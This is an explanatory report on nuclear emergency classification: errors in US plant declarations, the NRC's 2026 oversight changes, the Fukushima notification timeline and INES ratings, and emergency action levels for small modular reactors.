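In the lower classes, roughly 4 percent of declarations may have been late or missed. The NRC found 13 such errors from 2000 to 2009, and plants would have declared about 320 emergencies in that decade if the yearly number was about 32, as in 2013. That error rate would be better than the 10 percent allowed by the 90 percent pass mark for drills, but it includes only errors that came to light.

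### Late, missed and wrong declarations

The Vogtle emergency shows that a prompt declaration can still reach the authorities late. At 9:20 a.m. on March 20, 1990, a truck in the switchyard hit a support for a power line. Unit 1 was shut down for refueling. One of its two diesel generators was out for maintenance, and the other started but did not keep running. With no AC power for its safety equipment, the reactor lost its normal cooling, and the coolant warmed from about 90°F to 136°F. The plant declared a Site Area Emergency at 9:40 and restored power 36 minutes after losing it. Some calls to state and local authorities were late, partly because the power failure had also disabled the communication system the control room normally used for them.

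The threshold at Vogtle was 15 minutes without power. The plant crossed it at 9:35, and the declaration came five minutes later. The NRC's later guidance would have called for a declaration at the first opportunity after 9:35. Today the same event would probably be classified as only an Alert, because the reactor was cold.

A crew at Davis-Besse in Ohio declared too low an emergency class on June 9, 1985. The plant lost all the water supply to its steam generators for several minutes, which its emergency plan treated as a Site Area Emergency. The operators were busy restoring the supply, and by the time they turned to classification, water was flowing again, so they declared an Unusual Event. NEI's exception for problems a crew has already fixed would not cover this case today, because nobody was classifying the event during the repair.

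On August 6, 2005, the crew at Oyster Creek in New Jersey never made two required declarations. Sea grass clogged the plant's cooling water intake, and the water level behind it fell. The operators did not recognize that the level had met the EAL for an Unusual Event and then the one for an Alert. The NRC issued a White finding, partly because state and local agencies depend on the plant for the information they need to begin their own response.

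In 2006, the crew at LaSalle declared a Site Area Emergency because three control rods appeared not to have gone in. The rods had gone in, so the declaration was too high in hindsight, but it was right given the information the crew had. Calling it an error would encourage the next crew to wait until they were sure.

At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, the thresholds themselves were wrong. According to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, plant staff calculated incorrect EAL values for an Alert and a Site Area Emergency when they replaced the radiation monitors on Unit 2's main steam lines. On October 27, 2014, the NRC issued a violation with a White finding to the owner, Exelon. A crew could have read the new monitors correctly, applied the EALs within minutes, and still declared the wrong class.

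### What causes the errors

These events and the earlier ones have different causes, and a drill is a good test for only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Would a drill reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew misunderstands an instrument | Three Mile Island, 1979: operators took a dark indicator light to mean that a valve was closed | Only if the scenario includes misleading readings |
| The crew does not compare a reading with the EALs | Oyster Creek, 2005 | Usually |
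| The crew concentrates on the repair and classifies afterward | Davis-Besse, 1985 | Usually, if the scenario keeps the crew busy enough |
| The shift has too few people or its equipment fails | The plant fire of June 1991; Vogtle, 1990 | Only with a normal night shift and realistic equipment failures |
| The EAL's wording is unclear | Uncertainty over which backup power sources count | Sometimes, if two crews classify the same scenario differently |
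| The threshold is wrong | Calvert Cliffs, 2014 | No |

Waiting for confirmation can make several of these errors worse. An operator who doubts a reading may send someone to check it, which takes longer if that person has to cross the site or put on protective clothing. The fifteen-minute limit is meant to end the wait, but a crew that has already dismissed the reading won't think it has anything to declare.

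Unclear wording is the easiest cause to fix across the industry, because NEI can change the generic entry. A wrong threshold is usually specific to one plant, and someone has to redo the calculation to find it. NEI rewrote its advice on choosing instruments for Revision 7, partly in response to findings from emergency preparedness inspections.

### What a missed declaration costs the owner

The NRC treats classifying emergencies as one of the few parts of an emergency plan that matter most to public safety, along with notifying the authorities, assessing radiation doses and protecting people offsite. An error in any of these can therefore receive a more serious color rating than, for example, a weakness in planning for recovery.

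NRC inspectors distinguish between a crew that did not carry out a sound plan in a real event, as at Oyster Creek, and a plan that was itself defective, as at Calvert Cliffs. For a defective plan, they ask whether the plant could still have responded properly in a real emergency, and especially whether it could have given officials timely and accurate advice. A second EAL that would have led to the same declaration can make the finding less serious, but only if it was in place before the owner knew, or should have known, about the defect.

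The NRC rates a defect in an emergency plan as if the emergency had already happened, because the plan matters only once something has gone wrong. If the rating were reduced to reflect the low probability of a serious accident, almost any defect would look trivial.

A White finding usually leads to a follow-up inspection and closer oversight, but seldom to a fine. Owners dislike the extra scrutiny, but it is a modest penalty for leaving a county uninformed during an emergency. The scrutiny also comes only if someone discovers the error, while a declaration is certain to bring calls and publicity. For minor events, the owner may therefore still have a financial incentive not to declare. The shift manager's incentives are different, because a manager who deliberately failed to declare would bear most of the blame.

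### Retractions

An owner can retract its emergency notice to the NRC if it later concludes that the plant never met an EAL. A typical case begins with a fire alarm inside containment while the reactor is running. Nobody can get in quickly to look, so the crew declares an Unusual Event when the time for checking the alarm runs out. Workers later find a faulty detector and no sign of fire, and the owner retracts the notice. The NRC adds the retraction to its public event report and leaves the original text in place.

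Because the company can later retract a mistaken declaration, a shift manager has less reason to hold back when information is incomplete. If false alarms stayed on the plant's record as emergencies, crews might demand more proof before declaring.

But the owner also has an interest in having fewer emergencies on its record. It can spend weeks looking for a reason why a reading was invalid or an EAL did not apply, and no one at the company has a similar interest in finding events that the crew missed. Corrections are therefore likely to remove more declarations than they add. Inspectors can limit this by looking at what the crew knew when it declared. Because the crew could act only on that information, a retraction does not mean that it made a mistake.

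A retraction must depend on whether the plant met the EAL, not on whether the event turned out to be harmless. The rods at LaSalle were in place all along, but the EAL depended on what operators could confirm, and Lochbaum still counted the Site Area Emergency nine years later. NEI revised its retraction guidance in Revision 7 after plants had trouble applying it, citing a question that the NRC and industry had addressed in 2021.

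Anyone who counts declarations also has to decide whether to include those that were later retracted. Leaving them out gives a more accurate count of real emergencies, but a less accurate count of how often crews have to decide whether to declare one.

### Errors that nobody noticed

All the cases above are errors that someone found. If a plant crossed a threshold for 20 minutes one night and the crew neither declared an emergency nor recorded the event, it would not appear in any list of emergencies, retractions or violations. Neither would a miscalculated threshold that crews have not yet needed in an accident. A low count of known errors could therefore mean either that crews rarely make them or that inspectors rarely find them.

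A declaration in the record doesn't prove that the crew understood the plant. On March 28, 2010, a cable failed at the Robinson plant in South Carolina, starting a fire and leading to an automatic shutdown. About four hours later, operators started a second fire by trying to reset part of the electrical system before anyone had isolated the fault. The plant then declared an Alert. The NRC's investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the plant's symptoms and controlled it poorly. A list of that night's declarations would show only the Alert, with no information about the hours before it.

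The NRC's separate list of "accident sequence precursors" can help check declarations. It covers events and equipment failures that raised the risk of core damage by more than a set amount, whether or not the plant declared an emergency. The yearly number has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, according to NRC staff. This decline is good evidence that plants have become safer, but weaker evidence about how well they classify events, because a precursor may not meet any EAL, and many events that do meet one carry little risk of core damage.

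The most direct test would be to compare each plant's stored computer data with its EALs and look for periods when a reading was above a threshold and nobody declared an emergency. This would miss events that depend on something a person saw, and it would not find thresholds that were set incorrectly.

### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC is now reducing its inspections, largely because the record is good. In February 2026, its staff proposed the biggest change to its inspection and rating system, the Reactor Oversight Process, since the system began in 2000. The plan, which the commissioners approved on March 25, cuts direct inspection hours by 38 percent. A typical site with two pressurized water reactors had been due about 2,012 hours a year, which would fall to about 1,250 if the cut were spread evenly across sites.

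*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that inspectors will review drills, changes to EALs and emergency plans, and the upkeep of the preparedness program every two years instead of every year. Where a company runs part of the program centrally for several plants, inspectors need to inspect that part only once in each period. This is efficient if the central work is sound, but a mistake in it could affect every plant the company owns.

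The review of EAL changes is the inspection most likely to catch an error like the one at Calvert Cliffs. Under the NRC's *Emergency Action Level and Emergency Plan Changes* (2026), which took effect on July 1, it should take 10 to 12 hours every two years. That is enough time to check how the owner evaluates its changes, but probably not to recalculate many thresholds.

The NRC has also ended its separate inspection of the performance indicators. NRC staff explained that inspectors had found very few violations and thought the inspection took more time than it was worth. Emergency preparedness inspectors will take over part of the work. Under a July procedure, NRC inspectors are to review how plant staff develop, evaluate and submit the data. The NRC has replaced the indicator for sirens with one for the readiness of emergency facilities.

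Under another change, a White finding that an owner identifies itself no longer moves the plant toward closer oversight, though inspectors still follow it up. This makes sense for wrong thresholds, because the owner's engineers are far more likely than a visiting inspector to notice a bad calculation, and they should not have to fear that reporting it will hurt the company. The drawback is that the owner then faces little consequence for the error, even if it left the threshold wrong for years.

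The NRC also raised the threshold for recording its least serious findings. Owners still have to correct the problems, but inspection reports will include fewer of them, so outsiders will know less about small errors that could point to larger ones. At least one staff member formally disagreed with the new screening rules, and the NRC did not publish the objection.

The NRC has publicly defended the cuts by citing strong emergency preparedness practices and saying that inspections in this and other areas take many hours and find little. Serious findings of all kinds have been about 70 percent less frequent since 2015 than in the previous 15 years, and unplanned reactor shutdowns are about half as common as in the early 2000s. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top performance category for 2025. Given this record, it is reasonable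 for the NRC to change some of the ways it inspected plants 25 years ago.

The argument is weaker for classification than for equipment, because a missed declaration or a wrong threshold may be harder to notice than a pump that fails to start. A lack of findings is therefore less reassuring. NRC staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many inspection hours the agency needs. The agency was also having trouble with the old workload. In its assessment of 2025, it gave itself a Red rating for completing its basic inspections and a Yellow rating for having enough fully qualified inspectors.

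In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners tell staff to assess the combined effects of the oversight changes and the new reactor rules, with a target of December 2028, and allow them to increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. A decline in classification performance might be hard to detect, because the agency will check it less often. Staff can now make most further changes without a vote of the commissioners, and Morgan Lewis notes that the NRC does not always publish the notices announcing them.

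### The proposed change to event reports

In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broader set of rule changes, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight". The proposal would update the rules for reporting nonemergency events, reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, and allow more flexibility in licensing control room staff, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). Comments were due by November 9, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks*. In its February schedule, the NRC had planned to issue a final rule on November 23, two weeks after the comment deadline.

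Nonemergency reports cover events that an owner must report to the NRC without having declared an emergency. NEI petitioned the NRC in 2018 to remove these requirements, and the NRC agreed in 2021 to consider the request in a rulemaking. Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021) gives the existing deadlines as one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. Resident inspectors hear about many of these events anyway, so some of the reports probably give the NRC little new information.

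But when a crew wrongly decides that an event is not an emergency, the NRC may first learn of the event from a nonemergency report. Staff at the operations center can then ask why the plant did not declare an emergency. Revision 7 makes these reports more useful, because several events that used to be Unusual Events no longer lead to a declaration. A rule that kept prompt reports only for events close to an EAL would save most of the paperwork without losing this check.

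## Fukushima: the first day's notifications and the later INES rating

The best evidence of how written thresholds work in a severe accident comes from Fukushima Daiichi. On March 11, 2011, plant staff reported the loss of AC power six minutes after the tsunami hit. About an hour later, they reported that they could probably no longer inject water into two reactors. Nobody ordered an evacuation until four hours after the second report. Japan's thresholds resembled American ones, but crossing them only started a series of government decisions.

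### Two reports and a declaration

Japan passed its nuclear emergency law in 1999, after an accidental chain reaction at a fuel factory run by JCO. Article 10 of the law covered a "specific event", a serious fault that the site superintendent had to report to national and local authorities. Article 15 covered conditions bad enough for the prime minister to declare a nuclear emergency. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, aimed to fax an Article 10 notice within 15 minutes, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter in the interim report of the Japanese government's investigation committee.

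The table shows some of the criteria, as listed in *Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a review of the accident by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Problem | Article 10: report a specific event | Article 15: report a nuclear emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Power | No AC power for 5 minutes or more | No AC power and no means of cooling the reactor |
| Coolant | A leak that requires emergency injection of water | No emergency system can inject water |
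| Shutdown | The usual neutron absorbers fail to stop the reaction | Every means of stopping the reaction fails |
| Radiation at the site boundary | 0.5 millirem an hour for more than 10 minutes | 50 millirem an hour for more than 10 minutes |

The time limit for AC power was stricter than the American one of 15 minutes. But the IAEA does not count the criteria as EALs, because meeting one did not commit anyone to any particular action to protect the public.

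After an Article 15 report, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had to check that the event qualified and draft a declaration. The minister of economy, trade and industry would then take the draft to the prime minister. The law required the prime minister to declare an emergency immediately, but the government's manual added the words "if deemed necessary". Meanwhile, computers would forecast the release and the resulting doses, and officials would use the forecast to decide who should shelter or leave.

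The declaration also covered a very wide range of accidents. Either a reading of 50 millirem an hour at the boundary or a melted core could lead to one. In the American scheme, that reading falls between the field thresholds for an Alert and a Site Area Emergency, while a melted core would usually mean a General Emergency. A mayor who heard only that Japan had declared a nuclear emergency could not tell how severe the accident was.

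### March 11 and 12, 2011

The investigation committee's final report gives a fuller account of the first evening, in a chapter also called *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. The following chronology combines the two versions with the IAEA's review. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when the earthquake struck.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **March 11** | |
| 2:46 p.m. | The earthquake cuts off grid power. The reactors shut down, and the diesel generators start |
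| 3:36 | The tsunami floods the site. Units 1 to 5 lose all AC power, and Units 1, 2 and 4 lose battery power within another 10 to 15 minutes |
| 3:42 | Masao Yoshida, the site superintendent, sends the Article 10 notice |
| 4:25 | The shift supervisor tells the site's emergency center that Article 15 applies |
| 4:36 | Yoshida confirms this |
| 4:45 | The plant reports to NISA that emergency systems cannot inject water at Units 1 and 2 |
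| 5:35 | After NISA's own checks, the minister, Banri Kaieda, approves a declaration |
| 5:42 | Kaieda goes to the office of the prime minister, Naoto Kan |
| About 6:10 | Water no longer covers the core in Unit 1, according to TEPCO's later analysis |
| By 6:30 | Kan approves the declaration |
| 7:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency |
| 8:50 | The governor of Fukushima Prefecture tells people within 2 kilometers to evacuate |
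| 9:23 | The national government orders evacuation within 3 kilometers and sheltering from 3 to 10 |
| **March 12** | |
| 12:55 a.m. | TEPCO reports an abnormal rise in containment pressure at Unit 1 |
| 5:44 | The government extends the evacuation to 10 kilometers |
| 7:45 | It declares a second emergency, at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant |
| 3:36 p.m. | Hydrogen explodes in the Unit 1 reactor building |
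| 6:25 | The government extends the Daiichi evacuation to 20 kilometers, about 12 miles |

The governor chose 2 kilometers because the prefecture regularly practiced evacuating that area. Officials in Tokyo chose 3 kilometers partly because international guidance recommended a zone of about that size for immediate action, and partly because they had held drills at that distance. The order to evacuate out to 10 kilometers covered Japan's entire emergency planning zone, and there was no plan to follow beyond it.

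### Where the time went

The first evacuation order came 5 hours and 14 minutes after the tsunami. The table divides that time by who was responsible for each step.

| Period | Minutes | Who was acting | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:36 to 3:42 | 6 | Plant staff | Establishing that AC power was gone, and reporting it |
| 3:42 to 4:45 | 63 | Plant staff | Working out whether they could still inject water, and reporting that they might not be able to |
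| 4:45 to 5:35 | 50 | NISA and the minister | Checking the report and approving a declaration |
| 5:35 to 6:30 | 55 | The minister and prime minister | Traveling, and discussing the accident and the law |
| 6:30 to 7:03 | 33 | The prime minister's office | Issuing the declaration after Kan had approved it |
| 7:03 to 8:50 | 107 | The prefecture | Deciding whom to evacuate |

The interim report says a meeting of party leaders interrupted Kaieda's briefing. The final report says the meeting lasted about five minutes, from 6:12 to 6:17. Kan's questions took much longer. He asked whether the core could melt, how much power each reactor produced, and what the law said. NISA's officials could not answer many of his questions and had not brought the text of the law.

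By the time Kan asked his questions, the plant had crossed a threshold written into the regulations, and the regulator had confirmed it. His questions were reasonable for someone deciding whether there was an emergency, but he did not need to know each reactor's output to declare one. He might have needed that information later to decide what to do.

In *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public for the Accident*, Callen and Homma blame the delay on the number of approvals required and the time officials spent choosing protective actions. The two causes added similar delays. Approvals took 138 minutes from the Article 15 report to the declaration. The prefecture ordered an evacuation 107 minutes after the declaration, and the national government ordered one 140 minutes after it. If Kan had signed the declaration as soon as the report arrived, people might still have waited almost two hours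 for instructions.

Units 1 and 2 had lost both AC and battery power by about 3:51 p.m. Under NEI 99-01 Revision 7, an American crew would have had to declare a General Emergency 15 minutes later, at about 4:06. It would have had to notify local authorities and recommend protective actions by 4:21, four and a half hours before the governor's order. This comparison somewhat favors the American scheme because it assumes that the calls would have gone through. TEPCO could not reach the town of Namie by fax, telephone, satellite phone or hotline, and first sent someone there in person on March 13. Most of the towns told to evacuate learned of the orders from television and other media.

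The delay probably did little harm this time. Callen and Homma point out that the first evacuations came before any major uncontrolled release, and by half past midnight officials had confirmed that everyone within 3 kilometers had left. But nobody could have known that containment would hold that long, and the core in Unit 1 was already uncovered when Kan left for the party leaders' meeting.

### What the crew could not see

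The loss of battery power left the control rooms without lights or working instruments. The first report did not require either, because the crew could tell that the power was off. For the second report, TEPCO could not tell whether the emergency systems at Units 1 and 2 had stopped injecting water, so it reported a nuclear emergency as a precaution. This was the right way to treat a missing reading, and the report warned the government about an hour and a half before the core in Unit 1 was uncovered.

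Managers understood Unit 1 much less well than this quick report suggests. The reactor had an isolation condenser, a backup system that cools the reactor by condensing its steam in a tank of water. People in the control room came to think that the condenser was not working, but according to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), the site's emergency headquarters never learned that this was the control room's general view. The commission also found that information did not flow well even among the 27 people at the headquarters table.

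That afternoon in Tokyo, TEPCO's representatives told Kan that the batteries for the backup cooling systems would last about eight hours. Units 1 and 2 had lost their batteries more than an hour before. TEPCO's executives had received no detailed information from the plant, so they gave him a general description of how the systems should work. Someone who believed them could easily have thought there was time for questions.

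At 10:10 p.m., the plant reported that the water in Unit 1 was above the top of the fuel, when it was actually below. The gauge was not designed to work in such conditions. The plant had already reported the emergency by then, so the false reading did not prevent a declaration, but it might have if the Article 15 threshold had depended on that gauge alone.

### Forecasts without release data

Japan's plans relied on two linked computer systems. The Emergency Response Support System (ERSS) was to use plant data to predict how much radioactive material would escape. SPEEDI would combine that prediction with the weather and terrain to project doses. Officials had practiced with SPEEDI in a national drill in Fukushima in 2008.

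On March 11 the plant's data never reached ERSS. The equipment that should have sent it apparently had no backup power, and the dedicated data line was also out of service after 4:43 p.m. Technicians started SPEEDI without the data, assuming that one becquerel (one radioactive decay per second) was released each hour. The results could show which way a plume would travel, but not how much radiation people would receive. Over the next few days, NISA ran 45 more calculations with various assumed releases. It sent the first results to the prime minister's office early on March 12 with a warning that they were unreliable, and staff there did not pass them to Kan.

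Officials therefore based the evacuations on the condition of the reactors, according to slides published by NERIS (2012), a European network on nuclear emergency preparedness. The slides also show that aircraft measurements of the contamination differed from a model's results, even though the model used releases reconstructed after the accident. If the model could not reproduce the contamination in hindsight, officials had little chance of predicting it on the first evening.

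Callen and Homma conclude that dose projections cannot guide the first protective actions after severe fuel damage, because nobody can predict the timing, size or contents of a release. The evidence from Fukushima supports them on whether to evacuate, but SPEEDI may still have been useful for choosing a direction. Even the calculations with an assumed release showed where the wind would carry a plume. Local officials could have used them to avoid sending people the same way, but most never received them.

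### Japan adopts emergency action levels

After the accident, Japan changed its plans so that conditions inside the plant trigger urgent protective actions, and it removed all recommendations to use dose models for those decisions. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA in 2012, introduced three emergency classes with EALs: Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. Under the new plans, people within about 5 kilometers evacuate at a General Emergency, and those out to about 30 kilometers shelter. People near the plant who need more time or help, such as hospital patients, start leaving at a Site Area Emergency.

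Articles 10 and 15 remain in the law. Article 10 corresponds to a Site Area Emergency and Article 15 to a General Emergency, and the prime minister still issues the formal declaration. The reform therefore did more to address the time officials spent choosing an action than the time they spent on approvals. A future prime minister could still delay the declaration for an hour by asking questions, but everyone would know in advance which towns would have to leave, so local officials could prepare buses while they waited.

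### What INES measures

Fukushima's well-known "level 7" rating comes from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which is separate from any country's emergency classes. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990 to explain to the public how serious an event is, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009).

INES rates an event on its harm to people or the environment, its damage to the barriers and controls inside a facility, and its weakening of the facility's backup protections without any actual harm. The event's level is the highest of these three ratings. The last column below gives the releases that correspond to the upper levels, in terabecquerels (trillions of becquerels), with all the radioactive material converted to an equivalent amount of iodine-131.

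| Level | Name | Release to the air, in terabecquerels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | |
| 2 | Incident | |
| 3 | Serious incident | |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Hundreds to thousands |
| 6 | Serious accident | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| 7 | Major accident | More than several tens of thousands |

The IAEA's public overview, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, describes events at each level as about ten times as severe as those at the level below. Events with no safety significance are below the scale, at level 0.

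The country where an event happens assigns its INES level voluntarily. Almost 80 countries have appointed a national officer for the scale. In the United States, plants do not have to use INES to classify events or notify local authorities. The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* explains that the agency itself sends ratings for applicable events to the IAEA.

NISA gave Fukushima Daiichi a provisional level 4 on March 12. It raised the rating to 5 on March 18 and to 7 on April 12, when it estimated that the reactors had released about 370,000 terabecquerels. Most of that material had escaped in March. Japan had ordered people to evacuate out to 20 kilometers a month before it announced level 7.

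### Why a severity rating cannot be a trigger

The next table compares what officials declared during three accidents with the INES level that each one eventually received.

| Event | Declared at the time | INES level |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | General emergency, about 3 hours 24 minutes after the accident began | 5, assigned after the scale began in 1990 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Nuclear emergency, 3 hours 27 minutes after the tsunami | 7, after earlier ratings of 4 and 5 |
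| Fukushima Daini, 2011 | Nuclear emergency, on the morning of March 12 | 3 |

The two Fukushima plants show the difference between an emergency declaration and an INES rating. At Daini, three reactors lost the means to control pressure in containment, and the government declared an emergency and ordered people within 3 kilometers to leave. Workers then restored cooling before the fuel was damaged. Daini was later rated level 3, and Daiichi, where the government had made the same kind of declaration, was rated level 7. Both declarations were correct, because on the morning of March 12 nobody knew whether the repairs at Daini would succeed. If officials had waited for a high INES rating, they would never have evacuated anyone at Daini and would have acted at Daiichi only after the release.

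In *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), the IAEA advises against using a rating to decide on an emergency response, because responders have to act before people are harmed, while raters look back at what happened. According to slides the IAEA presented in 2006, the size of the emergency response does not affect the rating. If it did, a cautious evacuation would make an accident look worse, and a government that wanted a low rating would have a reason not to order one.

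An INES rating also has no deadline, so a country can publish one after an hour or a month and raise it as estimates improve. This flexibility makes the final rating more accurate, but a shift manager could not use a threshold that might change a month later.

### Criticisms of the scale

One criticism of INES is that it is less objective than it looks. Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale* notes that earthquake magnitude rests on measurements, while the severity of a nuclear accident is more open to interpretation. The IAEA addresses this with a detailed manual that gives raters criteria and worked examples. The manual works fairly well for releases, which have numerical ranges, but raters still need judgment to decide how far an event without a release weakened a plant's protections.

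Fukushima raised a harder problem, because a low early rating can reassure people who should be preparing to leave. The IAEA described prompt communication as the main purpose of INES, yet the accident's rating rose from 4 to 7 in a month. Each level represents a tenfold increase in severity, so the change implied a thousandfold increase. Part of that increase was real, since two more reactor buildings exploded and the largest releases came after March 12. But by mid-March, France's nuclear safety authority had already rated the accident at level 6, while the official Japanese rating was still 4.

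A regulator that rates an accident at a plant it was supposed to keep safe is also partly judging its own work. NISA, moreover, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. There is no good evidence that this kept the rating low, and NISA did lack measurements in the first days. Still, INES has no independent body that can overrule a national rating.

After the accident, the IAEA and its member countries agreed to review how they used INES. The IAEA's 2014 guidance includes an annex on rating severe accidents that are still developing. The scale remains a communication tool under this guidance, which is reasonable if officials make clear that an early rating is provisional and does not indicate what people should do next.

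Others object to the top of the scale. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both level 7, although Japan's April estimate for Fukushima was only about 7 percent of the 5.2 million terabecquerels usually given for Chernobyl. The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a continuous scale in 2011 that has no upper limit:

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

Here R is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. Fukushima would score about 6.9 on the April estimate, and Chernobyl 8.0. These scores separate the two accidents, but they depend entirely on an estimate of the release, which is hard to make early on. They also leave out damage inside the plant. Three Mile Island was rated level 5 mainly because its core was badly damaged, since little radioactive material reached the public.

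Simple descriptions of the levels can also mislead. Planète Énergies' *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes level 7 as a major release with widespread health and environmental effects, and gives Fukushima as an example. But Callen and Homma cite a 2013 United Nations assessment that found no health effects from radiation among the public there. They also report 51 deaths linked to the unsafe evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes, but INES ratings do not include such deaths.

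## Classification for small modular and advanced reactors

American and Japanese thresholds are written for large reactors with metal-clad fuel, water as the coolant, and pumps to circulate it. Several companies now want to build reactors that differ from this design. A small modular reactor produces up to 1,000 megawatts of heat per unit, roughly a third as much as a large one. Other designs replace the water with helium, liquid metal or molten salt. All of these reactors still need emergency classes, but their crews could not use many of the readings in NEI 99-01.

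### Why the old thresholds do not carry over

| Feature of some newer designs | What is different | Existing threshold it upsets |
|---|---|---|
| Coated-particle fuel | Layers of carbon and ceramic surround each tiny grain of uranium, in place of a long metal tube | Core temperatures that indicate failed cladding |
| Functional containment | Several layers, including the fuel coatings, together do the work of one leak-tight building | Containment pressure, or an open path to the outside air |
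| Passive cooling | Gravity, evaporation or natural circulation removes heat without pumps | Loss of AC power for 15 minutes |
| Slower accidents | The fuel may take many hours or days to overheat | Short times allowed before the class rises |
| Smaller inventory | The core holds less radioactive material | Percentages of fuel damage chosen for their effect offsite |

At a pressurized water reactor, the cladding counts as lost when coolant leaves the core at more than about 1,200°F. In many gas-cooled designs, helium leaves the core at nearly 1,400°F in normal operation, so a plant of this kind that used the same threshold would count its first barrier as lost whenever it was running normally.

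A higher temperature threshold would not solve the problem. Coated particles hold almost all their fission products up to about 2,900°F, but a sensor in the outlet duct measures the temperature of the helium rather than the fuel. If the flow stops, the gas at the sensor may cool while the core heats up. The radioactivity of the helium is a better indicator because it rises when coatings fail.

Suppose an owner calculates that if 1 percent of the particles failed and the helium escaped, a person at the site boundary would receive 500 millirem. If dose rises in proportion to the number of failed particles, the existing dose thresholds give these values:

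| Class | Dose | Failed particles |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 millirem | 0.02 percent |
| Site Area Emergency | 100 millirem | 0.2 percent |
| General Emergency | 1,000 millirem | 2 percent |

Engineers would then work out how radioactive the helium would be at each percentage. A detector reading at one of these levels could trigger a declaration before any helium had escaped. The plant would also need a threshold for time without cooling, in case the helium stopped flowing past the detector.

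If the worst accident in the owner's analysis damaged 0.5 percent of the particles, the dose would be 250 millirem, and no accident in the analysis would reach a General Emergency. The plant would still need the 2 percent threshold, because the analysis could be wrong or attackers could cause more damage than the owner assumed.

The barrier matrix can overstate the severity of an accident at some gas-cooled reactors. Some of these designs deliberately vent the building if a helium pipe breaks, because the gas carries little radioactivity as long as the fuel is intact. Under the existing rules, the broken pipe and the open vent would count as two lost barriers, which is a Site Area Emergency, even though the actual dose might be too low for an Alert.

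In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the coolant, so there is no cladding to fail. Radioactive gases leave the salt and collect in a separate treatment system. A crew would need thresholds for leaks from that system and for salt escaping from the reactor vessel.

### Passive water-cooled plants

NEI wrote a separate guide, NEI 07-01, for large water-cooled reactors with passive safety systems, such as the two newest units at Vogtle. These reactors can cool their fuel for about 72 hours after an accident without AC power or help from operators. They still have cladding, a coolant system and containment, so the guide keeps the four classes and the three barriers but adapts the system thresholds to equipment that works differently.

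The adaptation matters, for example, when a plant loses all AC power. At an ordinary plant, this leads to a Site Area Emergency after 15 minutes. The crew of a passive plant would learn more about the danger by checking whether the cooling valves had opened and the batteries were still powering the instruments.

### Performance in place of prescribed features

The NRC used to deal with small reactors case by case. It allowed 5-mile planning zones at three of them, including Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado that produced 842 megawatts of heat. Owners could also ask for exemptions from the emergency rules, but the public had little chance to comment on those requests.

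In a rule that took effect in December 2023, the NRC (2023) created 10 CFR 50.160, an optional alternative to the older rules for small modular reactors, reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and certain facilities that do not generate power. Owners who choose it still need a classification and action level scheme, but they have more freedom over staffing, facilities and procedures if drills show that the response works. Staff must show they can classify an event, communicate with responders, assess radiation and recommend protective actions. Owners set performance objectives each quarter and keep the results for eight quarters.

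The text of 10 CFR 50.160 has no 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency. If the planning zone extends beyond the site, the owner's plan must state how quickly the plant will notify the authorities. The owner also proposes the criteria for when state and local governments must be notified of an event.

This flexibility makes sense for a reactor whose accidents take days to develop. But the NRC made the 15-minute limit binding because existing plants had declared emergencies late. Under the newer rule, preventing late declarations depends largely on the time limit the owner proposes and the NRC accepts. Some designers plan to run several units from a single control room with fewer staff than a large plant has, so one crew might have to classify emergencies at more than one unit.

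Owners must also consider hazards from neighboring facilities. A reactor that supplies heat to a chemical plant might need an EAL for a toxic gas leak at the plant that could stop reactor staff from responding.

### How a planning zone shrinks to the site boundary

Under 10 CFR 50.160, a reactor needs a planning zone only where two conditions are both met:

- **Dose:** a person could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours from the release. The calculation takes into account the likelihood of accidents, the amount and type of material released, the timing and the weather.
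- **Timing:** people need prompt protective action that officials have planned in advance.

The EPA's rough formula relating dose to distance, with an exponent of 1.5, shows how much the zone depends on the release. The doses below are invented.

| Dose over 96 hours, a quarter mile from the reactor | Distance at which the dose falls to 1 rem |
|---|---|
| 250 rem | 9.9 miles |
| 4 rem | 0.6 miles |
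| 0.6 rem | Less than a quarter mile |

If the site boundary is a quarter mile from the last reactor, that reactor needs no planning zone beyond the boundary. The NRC then does not require a dedicated offsite radiological plan, an evacuation time estimate or a FEMA review, and local authorities do not have to take part in radiological drills. The plant must still be able to classify an emergency and recommend protective actions.

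A reactor may also not need a zone if its accidents would develop slowly enough. The NRC assumes that people need prompt, planned action unless the owner shows that officials would have time to decide what to do during the accident. As an example, it cites a 1988 rule on low-power testing, which treated 10 hours between the start of an accident and a major release as enough time.

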